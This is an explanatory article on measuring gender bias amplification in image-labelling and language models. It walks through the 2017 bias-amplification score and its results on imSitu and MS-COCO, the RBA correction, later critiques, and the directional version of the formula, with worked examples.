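# Bias amplification in language models: comparing gender association in training data and in model output

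## What bias amplification means and where the measure came from

Bias amplification is the amount by which a model's output ties a word or activity to one gender more strongly than the model's training data did. A model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. If most of the people cooking in those examples are women, the model can reproduce, weaken or strengthen that imbalance, and only strengthening it counts as amplification.

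*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the field's standard measure of bias amplification, using cooking as a running example. In the paper's illustration, women make up 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% of the people cooking according to the model's labels for new photographs, so the model has amplified the imbalance by 18 percentage points. It would have matched the training data if the second figure had also been 66%, and reduced the imbalance if it had been 55%.

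A program that learns from data can exaggerate the patterns in them, as an invented example shows. A model is given 100 new photographs of people cooking, 66 of women and 34 of men. Half of each group (33 and 17) are clear enough for the model to recognise the person's gender. In the other 50, the cook has turned away or stands in poor light. If training rewards correct answers, the model does best by labelling all 50 "woman", which will be right about two times in three. The labels then show 83 women and 17 men. Zhao and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that learns only to maximise accuracy on lopsided data may end up giving the majority label every time. For this reason, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, attribute amplification to the algorithm and argue that the dataset alone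 cannot account for it.

### The terms of the comparison

The training set is the data a model learned from, such as thousands of photographs labelled "cooking" or "driving", each with a note of who is doing it. The evaluation set consists of inputs that were not in the training set, such as new photographs. Researchers run the model on the evaluation set and compare its output with the training set. This comparison is sound only if both sets come from the same kind of source, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that they do. If the new photographs contained more women cooking than the old ones, a model that labelled every new photograph correctly would appear to amplify bias.

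Researchers count co-occurrences in both sets, meaning the times two items appear together. In a labelled photograph, the items might be "cooking" and "woman". In text, they might be "doctor" and "he" in the same sentence or within ten or twenty words of each other. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, use "doctor" as their opening example because it appears more often with male pronouns than with female ones. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, a public text collection of some three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for sentences containing both an occupation and a gendered term. Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned towards women, and "homemaker" had the strongest link to them, at 84.8%.

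To interpret that last figure, we need the base rate, which is how common each gender is in the data as a whole. By Wang and Russakovsky's count, MS-COCO, one of the two image collections in the 2017 study, contains about two and a half times as many men as women. An object with no connection to gender would therefore still appear with a man in roughly 71% of its images. Text can be imbalanced too. Bordia and Bowman found more male than female words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news and other articles. So the lean towards men in nearly nine in ten Dolma occupations may come partly from the particular jobs and partly from women being mentioned less often overall.

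A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. After "The nurse said that", it gives some probability to "she", some to "he" and the rest to other words. Phone keyboards suggest words this way, and chatbots use the same method to write whole answers, choosing one word (or piece of a word) after another. The training set is a body of text, often a very large one. The evaluation set is a list of openings or questions, and the researcher counts co-occurrences in what the model writes in response.

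### Why compare output with training data

Gender skew in a language model's output can come from at least two sources: the training data and the model itself. If women make up 90% of the homemakers in a model's output, and its training data resembled Dolma, where the figure is 84.8%, then most of the skew was already in the data and the model added 5.2 percentage points. The two parts need different fixes, because better data can reduce the skew the model learned but won't necessarily reduce what it adds.

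Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, built this distinction into a general scheme. They trace biased predictions to four origins: wrong or prejudiced labels, an unrepresentative sample, skewed numerical representations of words, and the fitting of the model itself. They call the last "overamplification". It can occur even when the labels are correct and the sample is representative, because the model relies on a small and perhaps acceptable difference between groups and makes it much larger in its predictions. This can happen without any prejudice on the part of the annotator, data collector or programmer. Shah and colleagues regard this as a strong reason for countermeasures beyond cleaning the data.

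Whether models amplify bias or only reproduce it is still disputed. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rejects the common view that models merely mirror their training data, and argues that studies typically find larger effects in model output than in either the training data or the people who wrote it. This is a broad claim about many kinds of bias, and it conflates a comparison with the training data and a comparison with people. A model may show a stronger bias than human volunteers do in an experiment and still faithfully reproduce its training text, if the text is more biased than the volunteers. Only a count in the training data can show whether the model amplified the bias or copied it.

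The comparison is also necessary because a model's output can't be reliably predicted from its training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech into languages where many nouns have a masculine and a feminine form. For each term, it checked whether the system chose the form that was more frequent in its training corpus. None of the systems followed these term-by-term patterns closely, so predicting a noun's translation from its more frequent form would often have been wrong. Their output did reflect the corpus's general tendency towards masculine forms.

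### What a score of zero means

The measure uses the training data as its standard. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) explain that a positive value means the model amplifies the bias in its data, a negative value means it dampens the bias, and zero means its predictions are exactly as biased as the data. A model can therefore score zero without treating women and men equally. If it learned from text like Dolma and made exactly 84.8% of its homemakers women, it would score zero for that word, while a model that split them evenly between women and men would score well below zero.

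In one experiment, Hall and colleagues divided pictures of clothing into two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, then varied how strongly group was linked to clothing category in the training set. The model amplified bias only when the link was partial. It amplified nothing when there was no link, or when the link was perfect and the bias could not increase. Zero amplification therefore doesn't show whether the training data was balanced or completely biased.

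This sets bias amplification apart from most measures of fairness. Wang and Russakovsky compare it with demographic parity, which requires a model to give a certain prediction equally often to every group. If the true answers differ between groups, a perfectly accurate model violates demographic parity but has zero bias amplification. That makes the measure suitable for tasks such as recognising what is in a photograph, where the aim is to match a correct label. It suits other tasks badly, and they give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They computed its bias amplification for two racial groups and found it close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at all realistic cut-offs, the groups differed widely in how often the tool flagged people who did not go on to reoffend. The labels in such work typically come from arrest records,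 which reflect a history of unequal policing, and a model that matches those labels reproduces the inequality.

Writing is closer to the second kind of task than to the first. There is no correct way to fill the gap in "The [blank] went on a walk", as Wang and Russakovsky observe, so someone has to choose which gender split counts as "no bias". That chosen split is the reference distribution. In the 2017 definition it is the training data, but the phrase "bias amplification" also circulates with other references:

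- *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares pictures of professions with labour statistics. By that standard the image generator Gen-4 exaggerated gender bias by 43.81% relative to US figures, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, reduced it. If a generator's training images were already more lopsided than the workforce, a faithful copy of them would count as amplification here and as zero under the 2017 definition.
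- *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) follows a model through repeated training on synthetic text, so that the point of comparison is an earlier round of the same model. It tracks how much less likely the model finds biographies of women than biographies of men in the same profession. For comedians the gap went from 0.10 to 0.19 over five rounds; for architects it shrank from 0.02 to almost nothing.

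Both are reasonable things to measure. Neither shows whether a model added anything to the data it first learned from.

Researchers still use the term in its original sense, including for biases unrelated to gender. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for students learning English, defines bias amplification as a disparity between groups that is larger in the model's predictions than in the training data.

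### From image labels to words

Zhao and colleagues introduced the measure for models that label photographs, but published it at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, where their paper won the 2017 award for best long paper. The work fit a language conference because the models' output was words, and counting how often "cooking" goes with "woman" in such labels is a kind of word count. In the first of two tasks, the models gave each image a verb, such as "cooking", and nouns for the roles in the scene, including the "agent", the person doing the cooking. In the second, they listed the objects in the image and the gender of the person pictured. The researchers took the true gender from captions that people had written for the image.

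The definition uses general terms, referring to an "output" and a demographic attribute but never specifically to an image. A footnote adds that the approach can apply to other language tasks and to attributes such as race. The paper's closing section proposes, as a next step, working out which noun a pronoun refers to.

Within two years, language researchers had applied the idea to text. Bordia and Bowman trained language models on three text collections and compared word associations in the generated text with those in the originals, using a different formula from the image paper's. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) credits the image paper with the idea that a word is biased towards the gender whose words it appears with more often.

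Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and restated the 2017 score in terms of words, using "word" where the original had "output" or "verb". Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, repeats this version and the survey's remark that it covers only individual words.

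The substitution is sound in principle, since a word is one kind of output, but it doesn't specify which text to measure. Stańczak and Augenstein keep the original instruction to compare the training set with an "unlabeled evaluation set". For photographs, this means pictures that nobody has labelled yet, which the model will label. A language model has no equivalent set, so someone must decide what to make it write, how much, and how close together two words must be to count as a pair. The survey also places the measure under word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which programs represent the meanings of words, although the score needs only counts. And it cites the 2017 paper as evidence that language-processing models amplify bias, although the experiments in that paper concerned models that label images. To test directly whether language models do the same, researchers needed a model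 whose training text was open to inspection, which is why Thaler and colleagues chose OLMo, a language model released together with Dolma, the text it learned from.

### Two genders

In all of these counts, Zhao and colleagues consider only men and women, "to simplify our analysis", and rely on gender as annotators perceived it, which may not match how the people in the photographs would describe themselves. They acknowledge this in their first footnote and add that a system in real use would need a finer analysis. In the captioned collection, they dropped every image whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman. Images whose captions mention only a "person" count toward neither gender.

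Stańczak and Augenstein list treating gender as binary first among the field's four main limitations. They argue that it can lead to misgendering and erase non-binary people from the results. Language has meanwhile moved away from a strict binary, with singular "they" in English and "hen" in Swedish. When they restate the 2017 score, they specify that it holds "under gender binarity assumption". Thaler and colleagues make the same assumption for OLMo.

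Counting only two genders can also distort the measure. The two shares must add up to one, so when men's share falls, women's rises. Suppose a training text refers to a profession with "he" 60 times and "she" 40 times, and a model writing about the same profession uses "he" 30 times, "she" 40 times and "they" 30 times. The binary count puts women at 40% in the data and 57% in the output, although the model used "she" no more often than the training text did.

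The basic score is not limited to two groups. The 2017 definition defines balance as one divided by the number of groups, which is a half for two groups and a third for three. *GECOBench* (2024), a collection of test sentences with controlled gender terms, uses a similar co-occurrence measure with female, male and non-binary versions of each text and treats one third as perfect balance. Averaging the individual scores into an overall score works less well with three groups, as Wang and Russakovsky showed with a constructed example. Most published comparisons have used only two groups.

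## How the 2017 score works and what it found

The 2017 measure starts from a simple share: of an activity's appearances with a man or a woman, the proportion that belongs to one gender. Zhao and colleagues call this share the bias score and define it as follows:

```
b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)      summing over every g′ in G
```

Here o is an output such as "cooking", g is one gender, and G is the set of genders in the data, man and woman. The count c(o, g) is the number of times o and g occur together. The denominator adds up c(o, g′) for each gender g′ in G, which gives the total number of times o occurs with any gender. Suppose a training set has 300 photographs of cooking, 198 of women and 102 of men. Then b(cooking, woman) is 198/300, or .66, and b(cooking, man) is .34.

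An even split gives every gender a score of 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of genders, so with two genders the score is 0.5. Zhao and colleagues treat an output as leaning towards a gender if its score for that gender is above 1/|G|.

The score is a ratio, so it does not show how many examples it is based on. Two women among three cooks give the same score as two thousand among three thousand. Rare items can therefore have extreme scores by chance, and it helps to leave out the rarest ones before calculating scores.

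### From one score to an average

The researchers measure amplification by calculating the bias score from people's labels for the training set (the training score) and from the model's labels for the evaluation set (the output score). For the output score, the model predicts both the activity and the gender. If the training score is above 1/|G| and the output score is higher still, the model has amplified the bias.

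The measure doesn't need correct labels for the new photographs, which Wang and Russakovsky count as one of its advantages. Instead, it uses the training score as an estimate of what a flawless model would produce, so it assumes that the two sets are alike, or "identically distributed" in the paper's term. This assumption is plausible for Zhao and colleagues' experiments, because each one took both sets from the same image collection. Zhao and colleagues also note that the evaluation set must be large enough for the shares to be reliable, and they used each test set in full.

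The headline number, mean bias amplification, averages the differences between the two scores:

```
mean bias amplification = (1 / |O|) × Σ [ b_output(o, g) − b_train(o, g) ]

summing over every pair (o, g) with b_train(o, g) > 1 / |G|
```

O is the set of outputs under study, such as verbs, and |O| is the number of them. The labels "train" and "output" replace an asterisk and a tilde in the original. The condition on the second line selects which pairs enter the sum. With two genders, it pairs each verb with the gender it leans towards in the training data, and an exactly balanced verb contributes nothing. Without this condition, the sum over both genders would always be zero, because any rise in women's share of a verb is an equal fall in men's share.

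The following example has three verbs. The figures for cooking come from the paper, and those for driving and reading are invented.

| Verb | Gender it leans towards | Training score | Output score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | woman | .66 | .84 | +.18 |
| driving | man | .80 | .90 | +.10 |
| reading | man | .55 | .50 | −.05 |

The differences add up to .23. Dividing by three verbs gives a mean bias amplification of about .077, or 7.7 percentage points.

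*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives a more compact form of the same calculation for two genders. It uses men's share for every verb, subtracts the training share from the output share, and reverses the sign if women had the larger share in the training data. Men's share of cooking falls from .34 to .16, a change of −.18, and reversing the sign gives +.18 as before.

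The formula takes the direction of the bias from the training data alone, so a negative difference is hard to interpret. In the table, reading went from a slight lean towards men to an even split, which most people would call an improvement. If the model had instead labelled only 30% of readers as men, the difference would be −.25 and the mean for the three verbs would drop to .01, although the labels for reading would be more lopsided than the training data, in the opposite direction. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022; a different Zhao) gives a real example. Women have a .52 share of "typing" in one of the 2017 collections, so a negative difference means that the model labels too few women as typing, which could reinforce a stereotype.

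The same paper shows that a mean near zero can result from large rises and falls that cancel out, as well as from no change. In an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, white corner pixels stood in for objects and two arbitrary groups of digits stood in for genders. One model had a mean of about zero because a rise for one pixel cancelled an almost equal fall for another.

### The "33%" and "68%" in the abstract

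People often quote two figures from the 2017 paper's abstract, which describes cooking as "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set and gives the disparity as 68% after training. Both figures are gaps between women's and men's shares of the cooking roles, not bias scores. Men fill 33% of these roles in the training photographs and women fill the rest, a gap of about 34 percentage points. In the model's labels, men fill 16% and women 84%, a gap of 68 points.

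In ordinary usage, "33% more likely" would mean four women for every three men. The actual ratio is two to one in the training data and a little over five to one in the model's output. The wording has since caused confusion. A University of Virginia news item repeats both numbers as "percent more likely", and Jia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2017 paper, write that the training set has 30% more images of women cooking than of men cooking.

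The gap between women's and men's shares also grows twice as fast as women's share alone, because every point that women gain is a point that men lose. For cooking, the score in the formula rises by .18, while the gap in the abstract widens by about 35 points. Comparing amplification across studies therefore requires checking whether each study measures a share or a gap.

### Activities in imSitu

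The first experiment used imSitu, a collection of about 125,000 photographs labeled with verbs and roles. A picture of cooking might have labels for the agent, the food ("vegetable") and the tool ("spatula"). Zhao and colleagues removed verbs that mostly don't describe people, such as "rearing" and "wagging", which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images.

In the training data, men were the more common agents for 64.6% of the verbs, and their average score for these verbs was .707, or about 2.4 men for every woman. Nearly half of all the verbs (46.95%) had a score of at least .7 for one gender. Shopping, microwaving and washing had mostly female agents, while driving, shooting and coaching had mostly male ones.

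The model was a conditional random field, which scores a whole set of labels together instead of choosing each label separately. An existing image-recognition network first turned the photograph into a list of numbers. The model used these to calculate a score for each verb and for each combination of verb, role and noun, such as cooking, agent and woman. It then multiplied the relevant scores to get the relative probability of each complete description, and chose the most probable one. Because "woman as the agent of cooking" had its own score, the model could learn from the training data how common that combination was and use this when the image was unclear.

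The researchers compared the training scores with the model's labels for the development set, a portion of the collection set aside for checking models during research. Mean bias amplification was .050, and .072 for verbs with a training score above .7 for either gender. For serving, men's share fell from .402 in the training data to .122 in the output, so a slight lean towards women became a very strong one. For tuning, men's share rose from .878 to 1, meaning the model labelled only men as tuning.

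The measure also has a ceiling. A share can't go above 1, so a verb like *tuning*, with a training score of .878, can add at most .122, however biased the model's output is. Fleisig and Song (2020), in *Bias in Language*, a Princeton lecture, give a similar case from language processing. Women were 5% of the managers in the text used to train systems that match pronouns to nouns, and the systems' output contained no female managers. The 2017 formula would count this as an amplification of only .05. The larger mean amplification for the most lopsided imSitu verbs is therefore notable, since those verbs had the least room for it to increase.

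Although the overall mean was positive, only 97 of the 212 verbs (45.75%) showed amplification. This is possible because the formula averages the size of the changes and ignores how many verbs went each way. The output scores of 154 verbs differed from their training scores by more than .05. If only 97 verbs rose, at least 57 must have fallen by more than .05. For the mean still to reach .050, the 97 must have risen by almost .14 on average. On these figures, the model greatly exaggerated the bias of a minority of verbs and noticeably reduced that of many others, rather than increasing bias by about five points across all verbs.

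The mean is more certain than the share of verbs amplified. Slides from a talk by Zhao and colleagues give the same mean for imSitu but put that share at 69%. If that figure is right, most verbs would be amplified, and the average rise among them would be smaller.

Chance also affects single verbs much more than it affects the mean. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) followed the same set-up in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* and counted 7,730 images in the development set, or about 36 per verb. If women make up 66% of the cooks in the whole collection, their share in a random sample of 36 cooks will typically be off by about .08. So even a flawless model would appear to amplify or reduce the bias of many verbs by .05 or more. Across 212 verbs these errors largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about .005 in the mean by the same rough calculation. An average of .050 is far too large to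 be due to chance, but a list of the "most amplified verbs" deserves some caution.

### Objects in MS-COCO

The second experiment tested whether the effect extends from activities to objects. MS-COCO has labels for 80 types of object but not for gender, so Zhao and colleagues took gender from the captions. Each image has five captions, and they assigned the image a gender if any one of them contained the word "man" or "woman". They removed objects that appeared with a man or a woman fewer than 100 times in the training set, which left 66.

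The model was again a conditional random field, but this time it predicted the person's gender together with a list of objects. It had one score for gender and another for each combination of gender and object, so it could learn that a snowboard usually appears with a man.

This collection was skewed towards men even more than imSitu was. The paper reports that 86.6% of the objects leaned towards men, with an average score of .65. Much of that lean may come from the collection's high base rate of men, which the 2017 formula does not account for. Knives, forks and spoons leaned towards women by comparison, and snowboards, boats and tennis rackets towards men.

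The model amplified the bias of 65.67% of the objects. It associated the kitchen items more strongly with women than the training data did, and it shifted keyboard and mouse towards men by over .100 each. Wang and Russakovsky, who reanalysed the released predictions, put the score for keyboard at .70 in the training data and .83 in the output. As with the verbs, the strongest training biases grew most, with a mean amplification of .081 for objects that scored above .7.

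The paper gives the mean across all objects on the development set as .036 in the text but .032 in the results table. The two values may come from slightly different runs. The text may also describe a version of the data with 67 objects instead of 66, because its figure of 65.67% equals 44 out of 67 and no whole number out of 66 gives that percentage. The difference between the two means is small and doesn't affect the conclusion. On the test set, the table gives .040, and Wang and Russakovsky report the same value from the released predictions.

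These results show that two models of the same family amplified gender bias on two collections, but not how much amplification to expect from another model. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether different types of model amplify more or less. Jia and colleagues later used the same kind of model on imSitu and measured a mean of .097, about double the 2017 figure, which suggests that the number can vary a good deal.

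### Correcting the model's labels

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA). It leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only the final step, choosing the labels. Normally the model picks the highest-scoring description for each photograph separately. RBA instead labels all the photographs together, looking for the set of labels with the highest total score that keeps each verb's gender split within .05 of its training value.

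These limits are corpus-level constraints, which apply to the whole batch of photographs rather than to individual ones. Each of the 212 verbs in imSitu has a lower and an upper limit, giving 424 constraints. RBA does not use the correct labels of the test photographs. It uses the training shares as its targets, so it relies on the same assumption as the measure, that the training and test sets have the same distribution.

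Checking every possible combination of labels would take far too long. The researchers therefore used Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that replaces each strict limit with an adjustable penalty. Each constraint has a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, that sets the weight of its penalty. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set all multipliers to zero and let the model label every photograph as usual.
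2. Count the men and women for each verb and compare the counts with the limits.
3. Raise the multiplier of every broken constraint in proportion to how far the counts miss the limit. If the counts are comfortably inside a limit, lower its multiplier, but never below zero.
4. Use the multipliers to adjust the scores. If a verb has too few men, "man" gains points for that verb and "woman" loses some.
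5. Label every photograph again with the adjusted scores, and return to step 2. Stop when the labels satisfy every constraint, or after 100 rounds.

Men's share of cooks in the training data is .33, so the limits are .28 and .38. In an invented batch of 100 cooking photographs, the model labels 16 of the cooks as men in the first round, 12 fewer than the lower limit requires. The researchers used a step size of .1, so the multiplier for that limit goes from 0 to .1 × 12, or 1.2. In the next round, "man" gains .72 × 1.2 (about .86) in every cooking photograph and "woman" loses .28 × 1.2 (about .34). The weights .72 and .28 come from rewriting the lower limit as a sum over photographs.

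Altogether, the score for "man" rises by 1.2 relative to the score for "woman". The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so this shift multiplies the probability of "man" relative to "woman" by about 3.3. That is enough to change a photograph's label to "man" if the model had assigned "woman" twice the probability of "man", but not if it had assigned "woman" fifty times the probability. The correction therefore first changes labels where the two probabilities were close. If this round produced 25 men, the shortfall would be 3, the multiplier would rise to 1.5, and the next round would change a few more labels.

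RBA needs no retraining, and each round uses the model's ordinary labelling procedure, so developers can add it to other models that predict several linked labels. If RBA converges with every constraint satisfied, its solution is guaranteed to be the best available, but this rarely happens in practice. In the paper's cooking example, the correction raised men's share from 16% to 20%, which removed about a quarter of the amplification but left the share well below the lower limit of 28%.

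The table below gives the results for both collections. "Outside the limits" is the number of verbs or objects whose output score differed from the training score by more than .05.

| Evaluation set | Outside the limits, before → after | Mean amplification, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, development | 154 → 107 | .050 → .024 | 24.07 → 23.97 |
| imSitu, test | 149 → 102 | .042 → .025 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
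| MS-COCO, development | 40 → 24 | .032 → .022 | 45.27 → 45.19 |
| MS-COCO, test | 38 → 16 | .040 → .021 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

On the test sets, RBA cut mean amplification by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for MS-COCO. (These figures are from the published paper by Zhao and colleagues. A version of the abstract on a co-author's website has 44.9% and 33.3%.) RBA reduced accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. The accuracy figures look low because the tasks are hard. For imSitu, the model had to name both the correct verb and the correct noun for a role.

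Even so, about two thirds of the imSitu verbs that were outside the limits before RBA were still outside them afterwards. RBA helped least with verbs that had only a slight gender lean in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias for these verbs lies in the images themselves. RBA applies the same adjustment to every photograph of a given verb, whatever the picture shows, so it can do little about bias of that kind.

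### What later work made of the correction

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) notes that RBA has to run a compute-intensive calculation on all the test images before the model can give a single answer. That is acceptable for an archive of photographs but not for a service that receives them one at a time. The paper also tested RBA on an artificially skewed image collection, with a target of no bias instead of the training ratio. Accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 88.5% for an ordinary model, a difference too small to matter.

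Jia and colleagues developed a successor that uses the model's probabilities instead of its final labels. If the model gives "woman" a probability of .6 and "man" .4 for a photograph, the 2017 method counts one woman and no men. Jia and colleagues instead add .6 to the women's total and .4 to the men's, and calculate the bias score from these totals. With this method, mean amplification on imSitu was .032, a third of the .097 they found in the final labels. Choosing a single label thus accounts for much of the measured bias, but some is already present in the probabilities.

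The paper's correction, posterior regularisation, looks for the probabilities closest to the model's own that keep every verb's gender split near its training value. It reduced amplification in the probabilities from .032 to −.005, and the number of verbs outside the .05 limits from 109 to 5. Amplification in the final labels fell less, from .097 to .067, because the model still had to assign one gender to each photograph. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%.

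A later test raises doubts about how much amplification RBA removes. Wang and colleagues, the five researchers who wrote the 2017 paper, returned to MS-COCO with a different measure, leakage. They trained a second program to guess a person's gender from the model's output for the objects in the image. They then compared its success rate with the rate for guesses from correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to match the model's accuracy. The second program guessed correctly 73.20% of the time without RBA and 73.31% with it. Its lead over guesses from the corrupted labels, which is how this measure defines amplification, rose from 12.85 to 13.15 points, so RBA did not reduce amplification by this measure. RBA is designed to bring the gender count for each object close to a target, and it can do so while gender remains as easy to guess from the objects as a group as it was before.

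A much simpler change can also outperform RBA on the 2017 measure. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the MS-COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off for "man" to correct this, which reduced mean amplification on the test set from .040 to .001. RBA reduced it only to .021.

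## Faults in the formula and the directional version

Adjusting one cut-off removed nearly all the amplification measured on MS-COCO, so the 2017 score must partly reflect something other than exaggerated associations. Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in the formula. They illustrate the first two with small invented datasets, then re-examine the predictions Zhao and colleagues released. The datasets have numbered groups and an unnamed activity, but they are easier to follow if the groups are women and men and the activity is painting.

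### Photographs without the activity

The first dataset has 50 women, 40 of them painting, and 50 men, 10 of them painting. Women are 40 of the 50 painters, so the training score is .8. Two models then label new photographs in the same proportions. Both always get the person's gender right.

- Model A labels every woman correctly but never labels a man as painting. All 40 of its painters are women, so the output score is 1 and the amplification is .2.
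- Model B labels every man correctly but labels all 50 women as painting. Women are now 50 of 60 painters, so the output score is .833 and the amplification is only .033.

Each model makes ten mistakes, all of which strengthen the existing pattern, but one model's score is six times the other's. This is because the formula uses only the photographs labelled "painting" and leaves out those labelled "not painting", where men are the majority. If "not painting" counted as a second output, men's share of it would rise by .033 under model A and by .2 under model B, and each model would average about .117.

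With three groups, the formula can miss the problem. Suppose the dataset also has a third group of 30 people, 20 of them painting. The first group has 40 of the 70 painters and is the only one with more than a third, so the formula measures only that group's share. If a model labels nobody in the second group as painting and everybody in the third, it makes 20 mistakes, but the score is zero because the first group still accounts for 40 of the 70 people labelled as painting.

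### Unequal numbers of men and women

The second dataset has 90 men, 30 of them painting, and 30 women, 20 of them painting. Women are twice as likely as men to be painting, but there are so many more men that they make up 30 of the 50 painters, so the formula treats painting as a male activity. A model that labels every woman as painting and no man as painting has exaggerated the real pattern as far as possible. Men's share of painters falls from .6 to 0, so the model scores −.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

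This error occurs when a gender's share of an item lies between one half and that gender's share of the dataset. Men appear in roughly 70% of the MS-COCO images, so the 2017 formula counts an object with a 60% male share as male, although it appears with women more often than chance would predict. The average score of .65 in the 2017 paper lies inside this range, so the error probably affects many objects.

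The 2017 formula gets the direction of the bias wrong for ovens. Men's share of the oven images is .56, which the formula counts as a lean towards men. But images with both a man and an oven make up only 1.03% of the collection, compared with the 1.29% expected if ovens had no connection to gender, so ovens lean towards women. The model strengthened that lean by labelling fewer of the people with ovens as men, which reduced men's share by .10. The formula scores this increase in bias as −.10, which lowers the mean.

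The imbalance also helps to explain the effect of the cut-off. The formula counts 86.6% of objects as male, so a general surplus of "man" labels raises most of the scores. If the model's surplus of 4.4 points (75.6% against a true 71.2%) were spread evenly, it would add about .044 to the scores of those objects and subtract as much from the rest. The mean would then be about .032, so by this rough estimate the surplus accounts for most of the measured .040.

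Wang and Russakovsky chose the new cut-off on a separate set of validation images, and it removed this surplus. The mean then fell to .001, which shows that the original mean came largely from overpredicting men in general. The .001 isn't evidence that the adjusted model treats every object fairly, because it comes from the same formula, which counts objects like ovens in the wrong direction.

### Wrong gender or wrong activity

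The third fault is that the 2017 score never uses the correct labels for the new photographs, so it cannot distinguish between two kinds of mistake. If "woman" and "painting" occur together too often in the output, the model may have labelled women as painting when they were doing something else, or it may have recognised the painting correctly but labelled male painters as women.

For keyboards, the correct labels show where the rise in men's share from .70 to .83 came from:

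- Among images of men, .32% contained a keyboard, but the model found one in only .20%. It was therefore labelling too few men with keyboards.
- Among images with a keyboard, 70% showed a man, but the model labelled 78% of the people as men.

The fault was therefore in the part of the model that predicts gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it. The training score of .70 is also about equal to men's share of the whole collection, so keyboards may have had almost no association with men in the training data.

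### The directional formula

Wang and Russakovsky replaced the single score with two, one for each direction. In the notation used for the 2017 formula, with o for an activity or object and g for a gender, their definition is:

```
directional bias amplification =
    (1 / (|G| × |O|)) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

summing over every gender g in G and every output o in O

y = 1 if P(o, g) > P(o) × P(g), otherwise 0

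gender → activity:   Δ = P(ô | g) − P(o | g)
activity → gender:   Δ = P(ĝ | o) − P(g | o)
```

P stands for a proportion, and the vertical bar means "among". A letter with a hat is a label from the model, and a letter without one is a correct label. So P(ô | g) is the proportion of people of gender g whom the model labels as doing o, and P(o | g) is the proportion who are actually doing o. The arrows show which correct label the calculation holds fixed and do not indicate cause.

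The value y depends on whether the activity and the gender occur together more often than P(o) × P(g), the rate expected if they were independent. If they do, y is 1 and an increase counts as amplification. Otherwise, y is 0 and the formula reverses the sign, so a decrease counts as amplification. This accounts for base rates and includes negative associations in the score.

Only y comes from the training set. Both proportions in Δ come from the evaluation set, so the formula compares the model's labels with the correct labels for the same photographs. A perfectly accurate model scores zero even if the training and evaluation sets differ, but researchers need correct labels for the evaluation photographs to calculate the score. *Men Also Do Laundry* restates the formula with proportions from the training set in place of those from the correct evaluation labels. The two versions agree only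 if the sets have the same distribution.

The second painting dataset, which scored −.6 under the 2017 formula, gives the following result for gender → activity:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actually painting | 30 of 90 (.333) | 20 of 30 (.667) |
| Labelled as painting | 0 of 90 (0) | 30 of 30 (1) |
| Δ | −.333 | +.333 |
| Painters expected with no connection to gender | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
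| Contribution to the sum | +.333 | +.333 |

The contributions add up to .667. Dividing by two, for two genders and one activity, gives .333, which correctly indicates amplification. The score for activity → gender is zero because the model predicted everyone's gender correctly.

The new formula also corrects the results for the first dataset. Models A and B, which had scored .2 and .033, both score .1 for gender → activity. The version with three groups, which had scored zero, now scores .178.

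The two directions have different scales, and Wang and Russakovsky recommend comparing scores only within one direction and on one dataset. For example, the proportion of men with a keyboard fell by more than a third, from .0032 to .0020, but Δ is only −.0012 because so few images contain keyboards. In the other direction, a rise from .70 to .78 gives a Δ of .08.

### Hiding the person

Wang and Russakovsky tested whether the two scores separate the two kinds of error by training models to predict gender and objects from MS-COCO images in three conditions: unaltered, with a noisy mask over each person, and with each person fully masked. Hiding the person should reduce the influence of gender on the objects a model predicts and increase the influence of objects on the gender it predicts. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals from five training runs per condition.

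| Images | 2017 score | Gender → object | Object → gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | .0101 ± .0040 | .0009 ± .0017 | .0267 ± .0127 |
| Noisy mask | .0141 ± .0080 | −.0042 ± .0014 | .0425 ± .0089 |
| Full mask | .0193 ± .0055 | −.0051 ± .0019 | .0491 ± .0092 |

The two directional scores moved as expected. The 2017 score rose as the masks removed information about gender, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the masks had made the models rely more on a person's gender when naming objects. The difference between the noisy and full masks is less certain because their intervals overlap.

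Amplification from object to gender varied widely between objects. For keyboards, it was under 2 percentage points in unaltered images and 31 points with the person fully masked. For knives, it was negative in all three conditions, so the models weakened the association between knives and gender.

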